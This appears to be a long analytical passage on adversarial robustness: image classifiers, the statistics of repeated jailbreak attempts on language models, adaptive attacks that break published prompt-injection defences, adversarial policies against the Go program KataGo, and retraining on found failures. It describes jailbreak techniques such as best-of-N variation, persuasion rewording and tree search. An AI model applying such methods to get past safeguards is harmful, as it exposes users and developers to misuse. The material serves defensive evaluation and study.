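Adversarial training has improved a good deal since these early studies. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests them with a standard set of four attacks. These are the most robust ones for each collection:

| Photos | Largest change allowed to each number | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended classifier, unaltered photos |
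| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 brightness steps | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

For changes of this size, the defended classifier no longer has a known error near every photo. The attacks turned its answers from right to wrong on about 18 in every 100 CIFAR-10 photos, whereas an undefended classifier typically fails on nearly all of them. But the defended classifier also makes about 13 times as many ordinary errors as the best undefended one. Part of that difference comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared classifiers of the same or similar design, the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so current ones may do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned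 categorization* (2026) reports a newer test on 1,000 ImageNet photos, in which the same standard attacks reduced one defended classifier's accuracy from 79.1% to 53.1%.

Tests with random noise can badly understate these differences. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with mild random noise kept its correct answer 99.1% of the time when similar noise was added to photos, and an adversarially trained classifier did so 99.6% of the time. Under deliberate attack, the first got almost every photo wrong, while the second got nearly half right. A developer who tested robustness only with random noise would probably think the two were equally safe, and might well choose the first because it was about 10 percentage points more accurate on unaltered photos.

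Commercial models that take both images and text also remain vulnerable to small changes. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and found an average attack success rate of 77.1%.

### What closeness means for an attacker

Even if every photo has an error close to it, those errors may be hard to find. The isoperimetric inequality proves that errors exist near noisy images but doesn't show where they are. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Approximate searches often work well for someone who has a copy of the model, as the experiments above show. Someone who can only submit images and see the answers has much less information to work with.

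Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually moves it a large distance from the original, and two altered photos at the same distance from the original can look very different. A classifier that resists every change up to some distance may therefore fail on larger changes that no person would notice.

Many attackers don't need to stay close to an existing image. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The streamers can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will tolerate that. Spammers create images from scratch to get past filters. The researchers looked for a real system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an original, but found no compelling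 example.

They also tested what was then the best defence for MNIST against small changes, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break. When they altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, the classifier got every digit wrong. They then drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and typically found an error within about six attempts.

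## How repeated attempts turn a small chance into a likely success

With enough attempts, someone can make a classifier misread a digit by drawing random lines across it, without understanding how the classifier works. Many attacks on language models work the same way. Because the models' answers vary between runs, a request that they refuse once may succeed later without any change. The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how likely each one is to work, and on how much that chance differs from goal to goal.

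### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds at least once unless every attempt fails, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

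With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the 90-attempt example to show how much a success rate depends on the number of attempts.

Turning the formula round gives the number of attempts an attacker needs:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
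| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This protects the system well when each failure risks an arrest or a closed account, but much less when a program can make the attempts overnight.

The formula applies only if the attempts differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that part of their experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* broke this rule. They had been sending the same prompt to a model with its randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts were in effect a single attempt. They switched the randomness on and reran the whole experiment. They now recommend counting the distinct answers a test produces, which would have exposed the problem.

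### Claude Opus 4.5 and goals of unequal difficulty

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test of repeated prompt injection. Gray Swan, an outside company, took attacks that expert red-teamers had developed in a public arena, selected those that had worked on several models, and measured how often they succeeded over repeated attempts. Anthropic published the results as bar charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% within 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed a chart from Anthropic's announcement that also covers rival models.

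The table compares the reported rates with what the formula would give if every goal had the same chance per attempt:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, reported | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, reported | 100 attempts, formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

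The formula's estimate is roughly right at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred, probably because 4.7% is an average over goals of very different difficulty. Attackers achieve the easy goals in the first few attempts, and most later attempts are at goals where the chance of success was always low.

If 63 of 100 goals each had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37 were impossible, the average chance would be 4.7%. The attacker would achieve 34% of the goals within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. Real goals surely don't fall into two such distinct groups. The attempts may not have been independent either, since a model that resists one attack will often resist others in the same style, and this would also make the success rate rise more slowly.

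The success rate of single attempts can therefore be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, each defence faced 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, and the roughly 20 that succeeded were spread over 12 goals. Another stopped only 95.6%, but the roughly 440 that succeeded were all on the same 10 goals. A developer who compared the defences by single attempts would conclude that the first was 22 times better, although it protected slightly fewer goals.

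*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that if a goal counts as achieved after one success, researchers can raise the success rate of any jailbreak just by repeating it on a model that answers partly at random. In the paper's experiment, making the answers more random hardly changed the average success rate on one attempt, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how the chances of success were distributed among the prompts. The same average can therefore lead to quite different results after a hundred attempts.

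Anthropic also tested its models against a program that refined its attacks over up to 200 attempts. When Opus 4.5 worked on code without extended reasoning, the program succeeded on 0.7% of single attempts and achieved 17.5% of its goals within 200 attempts. The formula for independent attempts would give 75%, so even an attacker that adjusts its methods can keep failing at hard goals.

The results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, are less encouraging. When it operated a computer without extended reasoning, added safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts by a third, from 28.4% to 18.9%. But after 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded on 92.9% of goals with the safeguards and 85.7% without them. If there were 14 goals, which would fit these percentages, the difference is a single goal and probably due to chance. The safeguards therefore gave no visible protection against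 an attacker with 200 attempts.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of repetition, though the models it tested are now old. The researchers wrote a program that randomly changed the form of a harmful request while keeping it intelligible, and sent each variation to a model until it got a harmful answer or ran out of attempts. The program did not use failed attempts to choose later variations. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and people reviewed the answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful.

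When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once in plain form, they succeeded on 1 of 159 requests (0.6%). With random variations, they succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The success rate again rose much more slowly than the formula predicts. If all the requests had been equally difficult, 41% after 100 attempts would have become more than 99% after 1,000.

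Running the program with up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, cost $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests.

Varying the requests worked better than repetition alone. Within 500 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the variations succeeded on 68% of requests, about 3.5 times the rate from resending the plain request. Resending the plain request achieved very little when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers.

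Resending a plain request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a weak model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and used an automated judge to score how specific and convincing each answer was. The judge found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but it found at least one for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, because more answers also mean more chances for error.

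When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a variation that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. If every such variation had a 20% chance, an attacker who needed just one more success would have an 89% chance of getting it within ten attempts. An attacker who needed all ten attempts to succeed would have a chance of about one in 10 million. In general, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the usual success rate, and it rises as k grows. Monteuuis and colleagues use a stricter condition that requires all k attempts to succeed, which gives a rate of p^k that falls as k grows.

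### How exponential curves average into a power law

Hughes and colleagues noticed that their success rates followed a regular pattern:

−log(success rate at N attempts) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of attack. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved. So each time the number of attempts goes up tenfold, that share shrinks by about the same factor. This is called a power law.

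This power law was puzzling because the failure rate for a single goal falls exponentially. The chance of failing all k attempts at one goal is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with each attempt and eventually falls far faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed both patterns. The failure rate for each of the 159 requests fell exponentially, but for most models the average over all of them followed a power law.

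They attribute this to the few extremely hard goals. After k attempts, an attacker has achieved nearly all the goals whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/k, and hardly any of those whose chance is well below it. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share with a chance below 1/k. If this share shrinks by a constant factor each time the threshold drops tenfold, the average follows a power law.

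In a large set of attack goals, half might have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter a 1% chance, an eighth a 0.1% chance, and so on. The share not yet achieved would then be 65% after 10 attempts at each goal, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. This share roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, even though the chance of failing every attempt at a given goal falls exponentially.

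In general, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of goals with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse holds under mild conditions, so a true power law can only come from a tail of very hard goals with this shape. This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had found, in which the success rate for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rose faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the curve.

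The hardest goals have the most influence on the later part of the curve, but an attacker with few attempts learns almost nothing about them. The two invented sets of goals show how serious this can be:

| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5, reported | Invented set with 37% of goals impossible | Invented set with ever harder goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 34% | 35% |
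| 100 | 63.0% | 63% | 67% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 63% | 84% |

Both sets come close to the reported results up to 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, an attacker would achieve no further goals in one set and about half of the remaining goals in the other. A defender can't tell from the three reported figures which set is closer to the truth.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

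Testers often can't make thousands of attempts at every goal, so they would like to forecast the result from a smaller test. The formula gives poor forecasts for hard goals if testers estimate each goal's chance from its own results. If a goal's real chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a test of 100 attempts will find no success about 90% of the time. The tester then estimates the chance as zero, though an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

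Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the chances are distributed over all the goals. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). When α is small, many goals have chances very close to zero. Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives, for large N,

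success rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of goals still standing follows a power law with exponent α, so a larger α means that it shrinks faster. In practice, the researchers mostly used a version that starts from the success rate they had measured after n attempts:

success rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

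If an attacker has achieved 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

The researchers tested this with three attacks, two models and two automated judges, making 10,000 attempts at each of HarmBench's 159 requests to establish the true success rates. Beta forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on only 100, were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the Beta method forecast 89.4% while the obvious method forecast 77.2%.

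They also used a simulation to study how testers should divide a limited number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts, making about ten at each of 1,000 goals gave the most accurate estimate of α. Making many attempts at a few goals would measure the chance of success at each goal more precisely, but would show less about how the chances vary between goals.

The attack that succeeds more often on a single attempt can succeed less often over many attempts. Feng and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with a program trained to write additions to a prompt and with one that changed the text at random. From fitted curves, they estimated that a single attempt succeeded about 27% of the time with the trained program and 15% with the random one. By 15 attempts, the random program was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program. A tester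 who made one attempt per request would have wrongly concluded that the trained program was more dangerous in the hands of someone who could make 1,000 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks reversed. The first attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 answers and the second could use only one, but it trailed by 50 points when both could use five. They had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

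All these curves describe attackers who keep trying for one goal. Feng and colleagues also work out the case where the attacker picks a goal at random for each attempt. Every attempt then has the average chance of success, and the original formula applies without any slowing down. At 4.7% per attempt, such an attacker would have a 99% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts. A thief who wants one particular person's password may be stuck with a hard goal. The tail of hard goals offers little protection against a thief who would accept anybody's password, because that thief can move on to an easier one.

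### Disputes about the hardest goals

Feng and colleagues checked whether the Beta distribution matched their data. The fit passed in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, was marginal in one and failed in two. The researchers attribute the poor fits partly to an unusual number of goals whose chance of success was close to 0 or 1. Even so, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts in the two clear failures were within 2.3 points of the true values. A poor fit seems to have little effect when the forecast goes only ten times beyond the data, but it could matter far more at a hundred times.

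Another difficulty is that a Beta distribution assumes every goal is achievable, so the forecast success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. Some goals may be impossible with a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks the request. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula in which a share π of the goals is impossible and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But a tester would have to know π, which is hard to estimate from a small test because a goal that nobody achieved could be either impossible or just very hard.

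Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests. On the smaller of the two models he tested this way, the attack eventually succeeded on every request, according to his main automated judge. But people who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of that judge's verdicts of harm, so it was much too lenient. With stricter judging, between 5 and 43 requests never produced a harmful answer. The attack could be unable to succeed on these requests, or its chance per attempt could be around 1 in 100,000, and another 10,000 attempts would probably not show which.

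Biroli also disputes that there is a clean power law. In his data the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. He proposes that the logarithms of the goals' chances of success follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard goals than a power law needs, so the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks faster and faster as attempts increase. He fitted both his model and the Beta model to results from up to 100 attempts, then forecast that share for larger numbers of attempts, up to 10,000. His forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models tested.

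If Biroli is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to underestimate the success of attackers with very large budgets. The earlier studies give some support for this. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well, and Feng and colleagues report that they underestimated more often than they overestimated. However, Biroli's long forecasts cover only two small open models, and he mostly used an attack that adds noise inside the model, which a customer of a commercial chatbot couldn't do. His results therefore give good reason to doubt a fixed exponent, but they don't yet show that his curve would hold for a leading commercial model.

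Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decline, as if models suddenly became much weaker after enough attempts. Biroli convincingly attributes this to the finite list of goals in any test. Once attackers have a good chance of achieving even the hardest goal, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, so the average failure rate follows that goal's own exponential curve. In his data, the change came later when the list was longer. The final, steep part of such a curve reflects one difficult goal on a list of 400, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about all possible harmful requests.

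An attack that has failed thousands of times may still succeed if it is repeated enough. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a secret out of an AI assistant that read their emails and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. He took this as a sign that AI companies' training against prompt injection was working, but still advised against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage. The formula supports his caution. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, there would be a 94% chance that all 6,000 would fail, but an attacker who made 500,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

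## How directed search finds failures that chance rarely shows

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failures, but many attackers learn from theirs. A combination lock with four dials opens at one of 10,000 settings, so someone who tries 40 settings at random has a 0.4% chance of opening it. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief who listens can set one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Random guesses open the worn lock no more often than a new one, so random testing would find no difference between them.

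For an attacker who learns, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ the chance that the second works after the first has failed, and so on, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k).

If all these chances are equal, the formula reduces to the one for plain repetition. For the thief with the worn lock, the chances rise from 1 in 10,000 on the first try to certainty by the fortieth. They depend on the system's errors, on how much each reply reveals, and on how well the attacker uses that information. A tester therefore can't forecast every attacker's success from a single measured chance per attempt.

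*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sampling with a program that adjusted itself after each round of replies, using both to attack language models. With 120 attempts, repeated sampling had an average success rate of 55.9%, and the self-adjusting program reached 72.4%. The program also achieved many goals that earlier methods could not. An attacker who learns may therefore achieve some goals that look impossible to one who only repeats.

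### A Go program that loses to weak play

The board game Go provides an unusually clear example. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that plays at a superhuman level, learned by playing against itself. This training left it with weaknesses, even though its opponent was always trying to win.

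In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. The researchers could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they did not use the network's internal values. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

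Training their first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn while the adversary was ahead on points, which let the adversary end the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

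They repeated the whole process against the patched version, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick also works against KataGo without the patch:

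| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no looking ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so searching more positions is not a practical defence.

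The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. It wins only by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo had been public for about three years, since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness. A directed search found both with a fraction of the effort used to train KataGo.

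The ring attack also worked on two other superhuman programs that the adversary had never played. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against them.

People could transfer the attack much more reliably. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used the attack against four more programs.

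By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as Kang (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. According to *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), Shin received a two-stone head start and had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The two cases are years apart, so the comparison is loose, but someone who knew KataGo's weakness could beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

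### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions based on the attack. These versions defended well against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against them, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings. Each percentage point of win rate took more computation than it had against the undefended program.

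Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. All three defended programs held up well against attacks that already existed. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each of them:

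| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
| --- | --- |
| Training on positions from the attack (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The attackers needed far less computation than the defenders. Against the first defence, further training raised an adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The adversary that beat the nine-round program used 26% as much computation as that program had.

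The defences did make attacks harder, especially for an attacker with little computation. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round program, beat that program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The original adversary had learned much more quickly to beat the undefended KataGo at high levels of search. Retraining and extra search together gave real protection against this new adversary, but not against the one that had used about five times as much computation.

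In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did fairly poorly against the program it had trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries had got stuck on unpromising strategies. They don't take the poor results as evidence that the three programs were robust, because the final adversary could beat all of them.

Adding new examples as attackers found them did not make KataGo safe from new ring attacks either. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a new ring attack against the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games, but the next adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536. The rise from 27% may only mean that this adversary was better than the one before it.

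In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained why the flaws persist. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it sees too few to learn how to handle them. They also come in an enormous number of variations, depending on their size, what is inside them and which stones surround them. An adversary probably finds one or two variations that work, more or less by chance, and exploits those without discovering the rest. Retraining then teaches KataGo about those variations, but it doesn't generalise smoothly from one variation to another, whereas people can handle them all about equally well.

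The researchers also found an attack that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents it from recapturing, and it loses a group it had treated as captured. Wu notes that the details of this rule make no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and he guesses that KataGo learned to ignore the rule for that reason. An adversary trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo learned to create positions where the rule matters, and it won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

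### Defences that had only faced old attacks

Researchers who propose a defence for language models often test it on a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

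The 12 defences fall into four groups. Some add instructions that remind the model of its real task, and the researchers raised the attack success rate against two of these from as low as 1% to above 95%. Some retrain the model on examples of attacks, and the success rate against one of these rose from 2% to 96%. Others use a separate filter to detect attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The rest rely on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. Against one of these, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the check worked and 95% of the time with it.

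These figures show that attacks exist but give little indication of how much effort an attacker would need to find them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also gave the search access to the filters' confidence scores, which help show whether an attempt is getting closer to success. An outsider who sees only a refusal would have less information. But the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who had limited feedback and still succeeded in every scenario. On a selected set of scenarios given to both, the people collectively succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69%.

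An attack designed for one defence can be a poor test of another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows this for programs that learn by trial and error. The researchers tried 432 versions of one attack on six defences and found little overlap among the versions that ranked in the strongest 5% against each defence.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Newer commercial models resist old jailbreak methods very well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

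The "fixed disguises" were standard ways of hiding a request, such as encoding it or splitting it up. In the persuasion attack, another model reworded the request once to make it sound legitimate, without seeing any reply. In the tree search, an attacker model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the ones that did badly and developed the others.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
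| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The rates for disguises and tree search are not quite comparable, because Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each one separately, but counted a whole tree search as one attempt. This difference in counting doesn't explain the gap, because even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had been for a different request, they would have covered only about 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

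However, learning from replies explains only part of the tree search's success. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker had much chance to learn. Persuasion, which uses no feedback, worked almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. For that model, a new and plausible rewording seems to have mattered more than a long search.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the weakest on the tests that all three took. But Franco tested it some months after the others and used a different attacker model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. The model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. So part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could come from a better attacker.

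Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved all the attacks by similar amounts. But persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and tree search only 1.7 times as often. Tree search even succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 on requests about child safety. These results make it less likely that the newer attacker explains the whole difference, though that attacker could be much better at persuasive writing. Franco accepts that the results support only the direction of the difference, not its size, and that nobody has yet tested Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

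The order of the other two models is also uncertain. If one or two judges are enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, partly because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%), Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Giving no answer stops an attacker as well as a refusal does, but a model that often gives no answer may also be less useful to other users.

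Other 2026 studies suggest that these rates may not generalise. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that disguised requests succeeded more often overall than any other type of attack, with some successes on every model. Old disguises may therefore have stopped working on Anthropic's models while still working on others.

Franco's attackers may also have been fairly weak. They were open models modified to stop refusing requests, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that such models make poor attackers unless they also learn how to attack. After training against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the best attacker in that study succeeded on 90–91% of requests, and on 82–93% against three models it had not trained on. The models and tests were different, so these rates aren't direct evidence about Fable 5.1, but they suggest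 that a trained attacker might do considerably better than Franco's did.

### Does retraining on found failures remove them?

The obvious response to a successful attack is to train the model on it. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) tested this on a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter had to block any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. The researchers paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but got past the filter, trained the filter on those passages, then measured how long the contractors took to fool it again.

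| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Contractor's time per success, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractor's time per success, with a software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 2,447 injurious passages came from a sample of about 100,000, so about 2.4% of the text would have been injurious without a filter. Even before it had trained on any attacks, the filter reduced this to about 0.003%, or roughly one passage in 33,000. Someone reading random passages at ten seconds each would need more than 90 hours on average to find an injurious one that the filter missed, while a contractor trying to cause such a miss needed 20 minutes.

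So filtering had made ordinary failures about a thousand times rarer, but people deliberately looking for failures could still find them easily. Training on attacks then roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find one. It had no visible effect on ordinary failures, though with only two or three misses to count, the researchers could hardly have detected an improvement. The contractors had an advantage over chance because they could write passages that the story program would probably never produce.

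The gain may be smaller than the doubled times suggest. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler reports that a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to find a glaring failure, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. He suspects that the filter had largely learned to recognise the contractors' style, which made it stricter on passages that looked like attacks but no more reliable elsewhere. He also notes that the filter was a small model and that the team updated it only once while collecting attacks with their final tools. He thought more frequent updates would force attackers to try new approaches and might make the filter robust more generally.

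Nine rounds of retraining on KataGo tested a similar idea, and new attacks still worked. In Ziegler's experiment, retraining seems to have removed some of the errors that attackers could find and left many others, rather than simply replacing old flaws with new ones. Passages that had fooled earlier versions of the filter mostly failed against the final one. Passages that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

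Newer studies find the same difference between old and new attacks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retrained game-playing and control programs lost their robustness when the attackers also retrained and changed the number of hostile players. For language models, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreaks from 62.6% to 0% on one model and from 73.5% to 11.2% on another. These figures are weak evidence about new attacks, given how the 12 defences fared against Nasr and colleagues, so the researchers also trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model.

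Nasr and colleagues think retraining gives meaningful robustness only if developers keep searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they search for. This approach has worked fairly well for image classifiers when the attacker can make only slight changes to each pixel. A Go player can make any legal move and a chatbot user can type anything, so developers have far more to search through.

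Tseng and colleagues still think that KataGo's weaknesses might be removable with enough examples. Defending against any one attack took little computation, and in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If developers could find varied attacks with much less computation, they could train against many more of them. Real attackers could presumably use the same methods, but developers can search before release and fix the weaknesses they find.

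## Errors an attacker can prepare for without touching the model

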